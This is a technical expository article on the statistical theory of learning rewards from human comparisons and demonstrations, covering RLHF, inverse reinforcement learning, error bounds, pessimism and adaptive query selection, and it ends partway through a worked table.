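# Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Online RLHF as Extensions of Preference-Based Reward Learning Theory

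## Learning a reward from people's choices

Preference-based reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. A person compares two pieces of behaviour, such as two answers from a chatbot or two clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. From many such choices, an algorithm estimates a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. A second algorithm then trains a system to act in ways that score highly. Together, these two steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

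People often find it much easier to compare answers than to write ideal ones from scratch. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this as a reason for collecting comparisons. Comparisons still take human time, so it matters how many are needed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved bounds for the case where all the comparisons are collected beforehand.

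Much real data falls outside the standard setting of preference-based reward learning. In online RLHF, the learner chooses each new comparison based on earlier answers. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner has no comparisons and infers the reward from an expert's behavior. The formulas for all three settings are very similar, but whether the theorems for the standard setting carry over to the other two depends on a few assumptions.

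### Situations, actions and rewards

In the simplest setting, the system sees a situation s, takes one action a, and the interaction ends. For a language model, s is the prompt and a is the whole response. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a language model is a policy. The value of a policy is its average reward over prompts.

Most of the theory assumes a linear reward, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where the features φ are known numbers that describe the response and the weights θ are unknown. In practice the features come from the last internal layer of a language model. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the smallest LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3. Real training usually adjusts the features along with the weights, so treating the features as fixed is a simplification.

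*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Suppose people care about two features of the response, courtesy (1 or 0) and length (in hundreds of words), with weights θ = (2, −1).

| Response | Courtesy | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a courteous note of 100 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
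| B: a blunt line of a few words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: a courteous letter of 300 words | 1 | 3 | −1 |

An assistant that helps the student through a whole exchange of emails faces a harder problem, because the professor's next message depends on the student's last one. The standard description of such problems is the Markov decision process. At step h the system is in state s_h, takes action a_h, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s_h and a_h. The process ends after a horizon of H steps. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, and its reward is the sum of the rewards at each step.

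If the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can calculate how often any policy would visit each state without trying the policy out. Otherwise, it has to estimate them from experience, and the errors in those estimates add to the errors in the reward. The professor's replies are an example of unknown transitions. Writing a single response is easier because one can treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and the transition then only appends the token to the text so far.

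### From rewards to choices

People are not perfectly consistent. Some students will prefer the blunt line, and the same student may waver from one day to the next. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, describes this with one formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

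In the example, people prefer A to B with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and A to C with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the reward to an Elo rating in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to K options:

P(a_i chosen) = exp(r(a_i)) / Σ_j exp(r(a_j)).

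When a person chooses among all three responses, the probabilities are 0.67 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.09 for C. To produce a full ranking, the person chooses the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49. The odds of A against B are about 2.7 to 1 whether or not C is available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It lets a theorist treat a two-way comparison as part of a larger choice, though people's actual choices may not satisfy it.

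Zeng and colleagues describe one way to derive these formulas. Suppose a person perceives r(A) plus a random disturbance and r(B) plus another, and picks the option with the larger sum. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of each choice is given exactly by the Bradley–Terry formula.

Adding 5 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so people's choices can be used to learn only differences in reward. A feature that has the same value for both responses in every pair cancels out, and its weight stays unknown however many people answer. This missing information does no harm in the one-step setting, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change which response is best. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero.

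The scale of the reward reflects how consistent the person's choices are. If the weights triple to (6, −3), the ranking of the three responses is the same, but people now prefer A to B 95% of the time. If the weights shrink to a tenth, the figure is 52%. Some authors write consistency as a separate number β and replace r by β·r. Choices then determine only the product of β and θ, so theorists fix one of the two by convention; Zhu and colleagues in effect set β to 1. Researchers who simulate human raters can adjust the scale to control how noisy the choices are. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales the true reward in its experiments until the average choice probability is 0.9, which makes the noise comparable across tasks with very different rewards.

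### Maximum likelihood

Estimation runs the choice model backwards. Each candidate θ implies some probability for the answers that people in fact gave, and the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the θ that makes this probability highest. Write a⁺ for the response a person chose and a⁻ for the one they rejected. With n comparisons the estimate is

θ̂ = the θ that maximises Σ_i log σ(θ·[φ(s_i, a_i⁺) − φ(s_i, a_i⁻)]).

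This model is logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. The same formula applies to trajectories, with φ as the sum of the features along the trajectory.

Suppose that 100 people compare A with C and 88 pick A. The two responses differ only in length, by 200 words, so the estimate solves σ(−2θ₂) = 0.88, which gives θ₂ ≈ −1.0. These comparisons don't determine θ₁, the weight on courtesy, because both responses are courteous. If another 100 people compare A with B and 73 pick A, then θ₁ + θ₂ ≈ 1.0, so θ₁ ≈ 2.0. Even a million more comparisons of A with C would not have determined θ₁. In the theory, coverage means how well the data inform the directions of the reward on which a policy's value depends.

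If all 100 people had picked A over C, θ₂ would have no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as θ₂ falls. Theorists rule this out by assuming that the weights lie within a known bound. Christiano and colleagues instead allowed for slips of attention by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so even the clearest preference shows up in at most 95% of answers.

### Three ways the data can arrive

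A developer may have a fixed set of comparisons before learning starts. For InstructGPT, as Zhu and colleagues describe the procedure, prompts came from an existing dataset, existing models produced K responses to each, and a labeller ranked them. Labellers' answers don't affect which pairs appear, so the theory can treat the answers as independent draws from the choice model. The learner can use only the differences between responses that the set contains.

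An online learner has more control because it can use all earlier answers to select a prompt and two responses before receiving the next answer. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on resampled versions of the same data, used each to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The clips also changed over time because they came from the current behaviour of the system in training. In the email example, a learner that has estimated the weight on length precisely could now choose pairs that help estimate the weight on courtesy. But because each pair depends on earlier answers, a proof that treats the pairs as given no longer applies without changes. If real users receive the responses while the system is learning, each poor response counts as a loss, and the learner may also be judged by its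 regret, which is the sum of these losses.

Demonstrations contain no comparison. The learner observes that an expert, given the prompt, wrote A. To turn this into a likelihood one has to state what the expert could have written instead, and the usual answer is anything whatever:

P(a | s) = exp(r(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(r(s,a′)), where the sum runs over all possible responses a′.

This is the Plackett–Luce formula with a very large K. The Llama 3 model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁵¹ possible responses of only ten tokens. Zeng and colleagues describe IRL as modeling the preference for one action over all the others, and RLHF as modeling the preference for one action over a single alternative. They note that the two coincide when only two actions exist. They also list a limitation, which is that the learner needs complete information about the set of available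 actions.

### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, made a general principle out of this resemblance. They propose to read many kinds of human signal, though not all, as a noisy choice from some choice set, the set of options that the person had. Their formula is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(β·r(ψ(c′))),

where C is the choice set, the sum runs over its members c′, and ψ is a "grounding" function that translates each option into the behaviour it stands for. For a comparison, C is the pair on the screen. For a demonstration, C is every trajectory the person could have produced. In both cases ψ changes nothing, because the options are already behaviour.

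The translation is less direct for other signals, such as switching a robot off. The person chooses between pressing the off button and leaving it alone. Pressing it stands for the robot's trajectory so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete. A press therefore counts as a preference for the first trajectory over the second, even though nobody asked for a comparison. A learner can combine several types of signal by multiplying their likelihoods, provided the signals are independent given the reward. It can also calculate which type should tell it most about the reward. In the small environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, it was best to request demonstrations early on and comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

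Geometry helps to explain that order. If the reward is linear and the person is perfectly consistent, one comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half. A demonstration makes one such cut for every alternative in its choice set, because an expert who writes A has preferred it to all the others. These cuts are reliable only if the learner has the right choice set. An expert with two minutes to write may never have considered a 300-word letter, and a learner that assumes she did will overestimate how much she dislikes long letters. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The learner can't observe an implicit choice set, and a wrong guess about it can spoil the inference. With a comparison, the learner at least knows which options the person was shown.

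The formalism gives a likelihood for each kind of data, and therefore a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE). It does not establish whether the estimate converges to the truth as data accumulate, or how fast.

### Two lines of research

The two fields began separately. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published three methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. This set is large and includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among these rewards, they used a heuristic that favours the one that separates the expert's policy most sharply from its alternatives. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng published *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method assumes a reward that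 is linear in known features and produces a policy that performs about as well as the expert, even if it never finds the expert's reward. Finding the reward and finding a good policy are separate goals, and a guarantee for one need not hold for the other.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the noisy expert. Many distributions over trajectories match the expert's average features, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the match requires. Under this distribution, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(θ·f), where f is the sum of the features along the trajectory, and θ can be fitted by maximum likelihood. This is the Plackett–Luce model with all trajectories as the choice set. They applied the method to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi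 drivers. On held-out trips, the predicted route matched the real one for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a rule that always predicts the fastest route.

To save computing time, Ziebart and colleagues modelled drivers as choosing only among a smaller class of reasonably good routes. The exponential formula is also exact only for deterministic transitions; for random ones, they assumed that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. The predicted probabilities also depend on whether the expert chooses whole routes or single turns. In their example, three equally good routes lead to the destination, and two of them share the first stretch. A driver who chooses among whole routes takes each with probability one third, while one who chooses at every junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time.

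The statistical theory of comparisons is older than their use in reinforcement learning, which began around 2011 on small tasks with hand-built features. Christiano and colleagues replaced those features with neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison. At most five hours of one person's time was enough to train agents on most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the study, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Part of the motivation for using comparisons was that people can recognise the right behaviour for a body unlike their own more easily than they can demonstrate it.

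Zhu and colleagues connected the two lines of research in theory. They analysed learning from a fixed set of comparisons as well as maximum-entropy IRL, which they treated as a Plackett–Luce choice among all trajectories. They also remarked that their error bound could guide a learner that picks its own comparisons.

### Which assumptions survive?

Let J(π) be the value of a policy under the true reward, π⋆ the best policy, and π̂ the policy that a learner produces from n observations. The theorems bound the suboptimality J(π⋆) − J(π̂) by a quantity that shrinks as n grows. For a fixed set of comparisons they rest on these assumptions:

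- The reward is linear in known features, and its weights lie within a known bound.
- People answer according to the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model.
- The learner knows the choice set, because it consists of the options on the screen.
- The choice of pairs does not depend on people's answers.
- The pairs cover the directions of the reward that matter for the best policy.
- In the many-step setting, the learner knows the transition probabilities.

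When the learner picks its own comparisons, the pairs depend on earlier answers, and the learner may be able to create coverage itself. If it learns from demonstrations instead, it no longer observes the choice set and has to rely on a hypothesis about what the expert could have done. For each change, which of the six assumptions can stay, which have to go, and what must a theorist add for a comparable bound to hold?

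## Guarantees for a fixed set of comparisons

Zhu and colleagues bound both the error in a reward estimated from a fixed set of comparisons and the value a policy loses by relying on that estimate. The reward bound holds for any set of pairs, however uninformative, but the policy bound holds only if the pairs cover the relevant directions of the reward and the learner accounts for uncertainty in the estimate.

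### The error in the reward

Let x_i be the features of the first response in comparison i minus those of the second, and let y_i be 1 if the person picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The MLE minimises the average negative log-likelihood

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σ_i [y_i log σ(θ·x_i) + (1 − y_i) log σ(−θ·x_i)]

over all weight vectors of length at most B. The proof sets the curvature of this function against the noise in people's answers. If the function curves steeply around its minimum, noise can move the minimum only a little.

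Differentiating twice gives the curvature:

∇²ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i σ′(θ·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ, where σ′(z) = 1/(2 + exp(z) + exp(−z)) is the slope of the sigmoid.

The answers y_i have dropped out, so the curvature depends only on the pairs and on θ. If no feature vector is longer than L, then θ·x_i lies between −2LB and 2LB, and the slope is never smaller than

γ = 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)).

(The lemma in the paper prints LB in these exponents, but its proof gives 2LB.) Now write Σ, without a subscript, for the matrix (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ, the covariance of the feature differences. The curvature in every direction is at least γ times that of Σ. This matrix also supplies the measure of error. For Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆, the difference between the estimated and true weights,

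‖Δ‖_Σ = √(Δ·ΣΔ) = √((1/n) Σ_i (Δ·x_i)²).

This Σ-norm is the typical error in the predicted reward difference, averaged over the pairs in the dataset.

The noise enters through the gradient of ℓ at the true weights, which equals −(1/n) Σ_i V_i x_i with V_i = y_i − σ(θ⋆·x_i). Each V_i is the difference between the answer y_i, coded as 0 or 1, and the model's probability that y_i = 1. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, these differences have mean zero, and if the answers are also independent, they largely cancel in the sum. A yes-or-no answer has variance at most 1/4, so the expected squared length of the gradient, measured in the Σ⁻¹ norm, is at most d/(4n), where d is the number of features. By a standard concentration inequality, the squared length itself is at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

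It remains to combine the two. Because θ̂ minimises ℓ, ℓ(θ̂) is no larger than ℓ(θ⋆), and a Taylor expansion around θ⋆ gives

(γ/2)·‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −∇ℓ(θ⋆)·Δ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ⋆)‖_Σ⁻¹ · ‖Δ‖_Σ.

Dividing by ‖Δ‖_Σ yields the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a universal constant. If the pairs never vary in some direction, Σ has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues then replace it with Σ + λI for a small λ, which adds λB² under the square root.

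Each assumption does its work at one point in the proof:

- The reward is linear in known features, so the curvature is a weighted average of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ. For a nonlinear reward, Zhu and colleagues' bound has an extra term that doesn't vanish however many comparisons there are.
- Features and weights have bounded length, which keeps γ above zero.
- The Bradley–Terry model is correct, so each V_i averages zero. Otherwise the gradient at the true weights has a systematic part that more data won't remove.
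- The answers are independent given the pairs, so the noise cancels.
- The learner knows both options in each pair and can compute x_i.

This list does not include coverage or the transition probabilities. In *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) study the estimate without a bound on the weights. They show how the number of features and the strength of the signal affect whether the estimate exists and how accurate it is, and they extend the analysis to data that do not follow the logistic model.

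Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. With the 4,096 features of a small LLaMA model, √(d/n) falls to 0.1 only at about 410,000 comparisons, and the bound still multiplies that by C/γ. No estimator can improve on this dependence on d and n without further assumptions. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) assumes that only k of the d weights differ from zero, which reduces the squared error from order d/n to order k·log(d/k)/n. If 50 of 4,096 features matter, that is roughly a nineteenfold reduction, constants aside. The estimator that attains this rate must search every subset of k features, which is infeasible. A practical alternative, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, comes close if the pairs satisfy a further condition on Σ. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and on preference data for language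 models, methods that exploit sparsity predicted choices better than the usual estimators.

### Large reward gaps

The constant γ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest reward gap the assumptions allow. Where the sigmoid is nearly flat, a large change in reward hardly changes people's choices, so the choices carry little information about the reward. The number of comparisons the bound requires grows as 1/γ².

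| Largest gap (2LB) | Probability of choosing the better option | γ | Comparisons required, relative to a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 124 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | about 6,400 |

The worst-case reward difference, 2LB, can be much larger than any actual difference. In the email example, no two responses differ by more than 2 in reward, but the longest feature vector has length √10 and the true weights have length √5, so 2LB ≈ 14 and γ is below one in a million.

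Only part of this penalty is an artefact of the proof. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) show that, for large n, the variance of the estimate depends on an average of the slope over the compared pairs, not on the worst possible slope. Even so, the error grows exponentially with the size of the true weights.

Their remedy is to record how long each person takes to answer. They assume that evidence for one option accumulates at a speed equal to the reward gap, plus noise, until it reaches a threshold. In their model, people choose the better option 98.2% of the time when the gap is 2 and 99.8% of the time when it is 3. A learner would need many answers to tell these rates apart. But the average decision time falls by nearly a third, from 0.48 to 0.33. With response times, the error grows only polynomially with the size of the reward, and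 the learner doesn't have to choose which pairs to compare. Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on preferences between images. The method is harder to apply to text, because the recorded time includes reading time, which varies with the text.

Predicting choices is easier than estimating rewards, because a learner can predict a near-certain choice correctly without knowing how large the reward gap is. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives finite-sample bounds for DPO, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The bounds cover neural networks and don't require choice probabilities to be bounded away from 0 and 1.

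### An accurate reward and a bad policy

A small error in the Σ-norm means that the learner predicts the reward differences in its dataset well, but the best policy may depend on other differences. In the email example, a learner that has seen only comparisons of A with C could estimate the weight on courtesy as −2 instead of 2 without increasing its error in the Σ-norm, and it would then send the blunt line B.

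That failure comes from having no data at all on courtesy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a subtler case, in which the data cover the best action well and the MLE still leads to a bad choice. It has one prompt and four actions. The true weights on the two features are −1 and 0.1. (A third feature, zero for every action, serves only to make the weights sum to zero, a convention in their setup.)

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the dataset |
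|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 against a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 | n − 1 against a₁, one against a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | one against a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

The actions a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, so the n − 1 comparisons between them determine only the second weight. Only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ gives information about the first weight. The person should prefer a₃ but picks a₂ with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. When that happens, the estimate of the first weight is almost always positive, so a greedy learner, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward, picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 compared with a₄. The expected loss is therefore roughly 0.27 or more, above the lower bound of 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues prove for every n above 1. More data doesn't help, because every additional comparison is between a₁ and a₂.

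The Σ-norm error still shrinks, as the theorem guarantees. The first weight contributes its squared error divided by n to the squared norm. With the example's bound B = 2, the estimate of this weight ends up near 1.4, while the true value is −1. At n = 500, this error adds only about 0.01 to the squared norm.

The learner has plenty of information about a₄, even though a₄ was never compared with any other action. This is because a₄ differs from a₃ by one extra unit of the second feature, which is also the difference between a₁ and a₂. Coverage concerns directions in feature space, not individual actions. The greedy learner fails because it overestimates actions it has very little information about, and taking the maximum favours such overestimates. Zhu and colleagues link this to a 2022 observation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy trains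 against a learned reward.

### Pessimism

The remedy is to score each policy by the lowest value still consistent with the data. The reward bound supplies the set of plausible weights, namely all θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ ≤ f, where f is the right-hand side of the theorem. Let φ̄_π be the average features of the responses that π gives, and let v be a fixed reference vector. The pessimistic value is

Ĵ(π) = θ̂·(φ̄_π − v) − f·‖φ̄_π − v‖_Σ⁻¹.

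Ĵ(π) equals the estimated value of π minus a penalty, which is large when the dataset contains little information about the direction from v to φ̄_π. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest Ĵ.

To see why this works, measure the true value J relative to v as well, and split the loss:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The difference Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂) can't be positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. Nor can Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂), provided the true weights lie in the plausible set, because Ĵ takes the minimum over that set. Only J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆) remains, and it is at most twice the penalty on π⋆. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

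J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · ‖φ̄_π⋆ − v‖_Σ⁻¹.

The last factor, the coverage term, involves only the best policy. A greedy learner has no such guarantee, because it may overestimate the value of the policy it picks. To rule that out, the data would have to cover every policy it might pick.

In the email example, suppose a fraction p of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are between A and C. With B as the reference, the coverage term for A is 1/√p. It is 1.4 when half the comparisons are between A and B, and 10 when one in a hundred is. The developer would need 50 times as many comparisons in total in the second case to make up for the difference.

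The reference vector v matters because comparisons depend only on differences in reward. If every comparison is between A and C, which are equally courteous, the absolute reward of A remains unknown and the coverage term with v = 0 is infinite. Setting v to the features of C makes the term 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) measures coverage relative to a reference policy for the same reason, and extends the linear theory to labels that are corrupted or altered for privacy.

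In the four-action problem, with a₃ as the reference, the coverage term for a₄ is √(n/(n − 1)), which is close to 1. If the true weights lie in the plausible set, the pessimistic values of a₁ and a₂ can't exceed their true values of −0.9 and −1, while a₃ has a pessimistic value of 0. So the learner picks a₃ or a₄ and loses at most 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem with n from 10 to 500, repeating each sample size 100 times. As n grew, the Σ-norm error of the MLE fell, but the greedy policy still performed poorly. The loss of the pessimistic policy shrank towards zero. These results confirm the theorem on a problem designed to separate the two methods, so they don't show how often the MLE fails elsewhere. The simulation also presumably used a much smaller penalty than the proof prescribes. With the prescribed penalty, the pessimistic learner would need about 25 million comparisons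 before it ranked a₄ above a₃, even with C = 1, because 1/γ is about 290 in this problem.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any coverage level Λ of at least 2, more than six features and a large enough n, Zhu and colleagues construct problems on which every learner loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). In these problems, each prompt has two nearly equal candidates for the best response, and one of them rarely appears in the comparisons, so the learner often has to guess. This lower bound matches the upper bound in d, n and Λ, but it doesn't show that the dependence on γ is necessary. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound in terms of coverage and dimension for every method that uses only fixed preference data, including DPO.

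On easier problems, the loss can fall faster than 1/√n. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that it falls exponentially in n when the model class is fixed and the reference policy generated the data. This is compatible with the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues because the reward gaps in their hard problems shrink as n grows. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model also permits faster rates, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses fixed comparisons with this penalty.

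Nobody can compute the pessimistic value exactly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers often keep the new policy close to the original model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and that this has a similar effect because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead builds the pessimism into the reward by fine-tuning the reward model. In tests with relatively small language models, a policy that maximised this reward with no penalty for moving away from the original model matched or beat several standard methods on film reviews and text summaries.

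### Rankings of several responses

When a person ranks K responses, the learner can use the full Plackett–Luce likelihood or split the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat each as a separate comparison. OpenAI split the rankings for InstructGPT. Under the Plackett–Luce model, each pair on its own follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but the pairs are not independent. For example, if a person ranks A above B and B above C, the comparison between A and C adds no information.

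Zhu and colleagues show that both estimates converge at the rate √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where n now counts rankings, and that both lead to good policies when combined with pessimism. Their bound for the full likelihood has an additional factor of K², which they attribute to a loose analysis. Despite this larger bound, the full likelihood is more accurate for large n. In simulations with three random features, it had the smaller error for rankings of four responses, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine.

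### Comparisons of whole trajectories

If people compare trajectories, x_i becomes the difference between two sums of features, and the derivation of the reward bound goes through as before. The largest possible reward gap is now H times as large, so

γ = 1/(2 + exp(2HLB) + exp(−2HLB)).

The paper's Lemma 5.1 omits the growing exponential, but its proof includes it. If the gap can be as large as 1 in a single step, γ falls from 0.197 for one step to about 0.00005 for ten. γ falls less if the rewards per step are smaller, so that the total stays within a fixed range.

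The policy bound relies on pessimism, which requires knowing how often each candidate policy visits each state, so Zhu and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities. They also consider people who compare two single actions by the total reward each would bring if the best policy were followed afterwards. The same estimator works there, but it bounds only the value of continuing optimally, and pessimism requires a bound for each candidate policy. They leave open the case of action comparisons with poor coverage.

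Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, remove the assumption of known transitions. Their algorithm fits a reward to the comparisons and, at the same time, a value function that predicts the future reward from each state and action. It repeatedly chooses a reward and value function that fit the data but make the current policy look poor, then shifts the policy towards actions with higher predicted value. For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the leading term of the loss is of order

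H²·√(C_sa/n),

multiplied by constants that depend on the choice model. Here C_sa is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that generated the data does. The learner needs such coverage of states and actions, not of entire trajectories. The flattening of the sigmoid enters through the choice-model constants, which Ren and Xie treat as fixed.

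Instead of assuming known transitions, Ren and Xie assume that the learner's class of reward functions contains the true one and that its class of value functions is rich enough to represent one-step predictions under any candidate reward. The reward does not have to be linear. They also prove that the factor H² is unavoidable when each trajectory comes with one noisy numerical score instead of a comparison. The hard example in their proof has deterministic transitions and only two actions, so the difficulty comes from compressing H rewards into one label, not from unknown dynamics.

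The additive form of the reward matters too. Suppose a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, as when an assistant must get every message in a long exchange right. Ren and Xie show that a learner with one success-or-failure label per trajectory may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with good coverage.

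## Guarantees when the comparisons are chosen adaptively

Bounds of nearly the same form hold when the learner picks its own comparisons. The error in the estimated reward grows by a logarithmic factor, but the learner can ask about whatever the data don't yet cover. The bounds still assume a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry model and a known choice set.

### Where the fixed-data proof fails

Suppose that A and B are equally good, so people pick each of them half the time. A learner asks one person to compare them. If she picks A, the learner stops, and if she picks B, it asks a second person. The share of answers in favour of A is then 100% with probability 1/2, 50% with probability 1/4 and zero with probability 1/4. This share averages 62.5% rather than 50%, a bias that arises because the decision to ask again depends on the first answer.

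The same dependence breaks one step of the fixed-data proof. As before, x_i is the feature difference in comparison i, and V_i is the difference between the answer and its probability under the true weights. The proof squares the length of the noise term Σ_i V_i x_i, measured with the inverse of the matrix Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ. Expanding the square gives a term with V_i V_j for every i and j. If the pairs don't depend on the answers, the terms with i ≠ j average zero, and the rest average at most d/4 in total. But if the learner chose later pairs based on V_i, the matrix depends on V_i, and the terms with i ≠ j may not average zero. The other half of the proof, which concerns curvature, holds for any set of pairs.

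### Confidence sets for adaptive data

Whatever happened earlier, the noise V_t in the next answer has mean zero once the learner has chosen a pair x_t. A running sum of such terms is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler can choose each stake, which corresponds to x_t, based on past results, but no betting system changes the expected winnings.

Write S_t = Σ_{s≤t} V_s x_s for the accumulated noise and M_t = λI + Σ_{s≤t} x_s x_sᵀ for the accumulated information, where λ is a positive constant that makes M_t invertible. Fix a vector u and consider

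Z_t(u) = exp(u·S_t − Σ_{s≤t} (u·x_s)²/8).

Because V_s averages zero and lies in an interval of length 1, each round multiplies Z_t(u) by a factor that averages at most 1. So Z_t(u) also averages at most 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Averaging over a normal distribution of vectors u extends the bound to all directions together. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every round t,

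‖S_t‖²_M_t⁻¹ ≤ ¼·log(det M_t / λ^d) + ½·log(1/δ).

Statisticians call such a bound self-normalised, because the matrix that measures the noise comes from the same data as the noise. If no feature difference is longer than 1, the first term is at most (d/4)·log(1 + t/(λd)). For fixed data it was d/4, so choosing the comparisons adaptively adds a logarithmic factor. That factor is 4.6 with 4,096 features, 410,000 comparisons and λ = 1.

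The curvature step then gives a confidence set for the weights: ‖θ̂_t − θ⋆‖_M_t ≤ f_t, where f_t is of order

(1/γ)·√(d·log(1 + t/(λd)) + log(1/δ)),

plus a small term for λ. The constant γ is again the smallest slope of the sigmoid. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, use a set of this form, which Louis Faury and colleagues had derived a year earlier. It holds at all rounds at once, so the learner can inspect its estimate after every answer and stop whenever it likes. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, sharpen it by weighting each pair by the slope of the sigmoid at that pair's estimated reward gap, where the cruder version applies the smallest slope to every pair.

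The argument needs a new assumption, that V_t has mean zero given all earlier answers. The assumption fails if the learner shows the same person the same pair twice and she repeats her first answer from memory.

### Asking about the least-covered pair

Zhu and colleagues suggest querying the prompt and two responses whose feature difference x has the largest norm ‖x‖_M⁻¹. We call the square of this norm, x·M⁻¹x, the pair's surprise. It is large when earlier comparisons contain little information about the pair.

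In the email example, the feature differences are (1, 1) for A and B, (0, 2) for A and C, and (1, 3) for B and C, up to sign. With λ = 1 and no data, M is the identity matrix and the surprise is just the squared length, so the learner starts with B and C, whose surprise is 10. The information matrix becomes

M₁ = [[2, 3], [3, 10]], with determinant 11 and inverse (1/11)·[[10, −3], [−3, 2]].

The surprise of A and B falls from 2 to (10 − 3 − 3 + 2)/11 ≈ 0.55. The same calculation for the other pairs and rounds gives:

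| Round | A and B | A and C | B and C | The learner asks about | Determinant of M afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | B and C | 11 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.91 | B and C | 21 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.48 | A and C | 33 |

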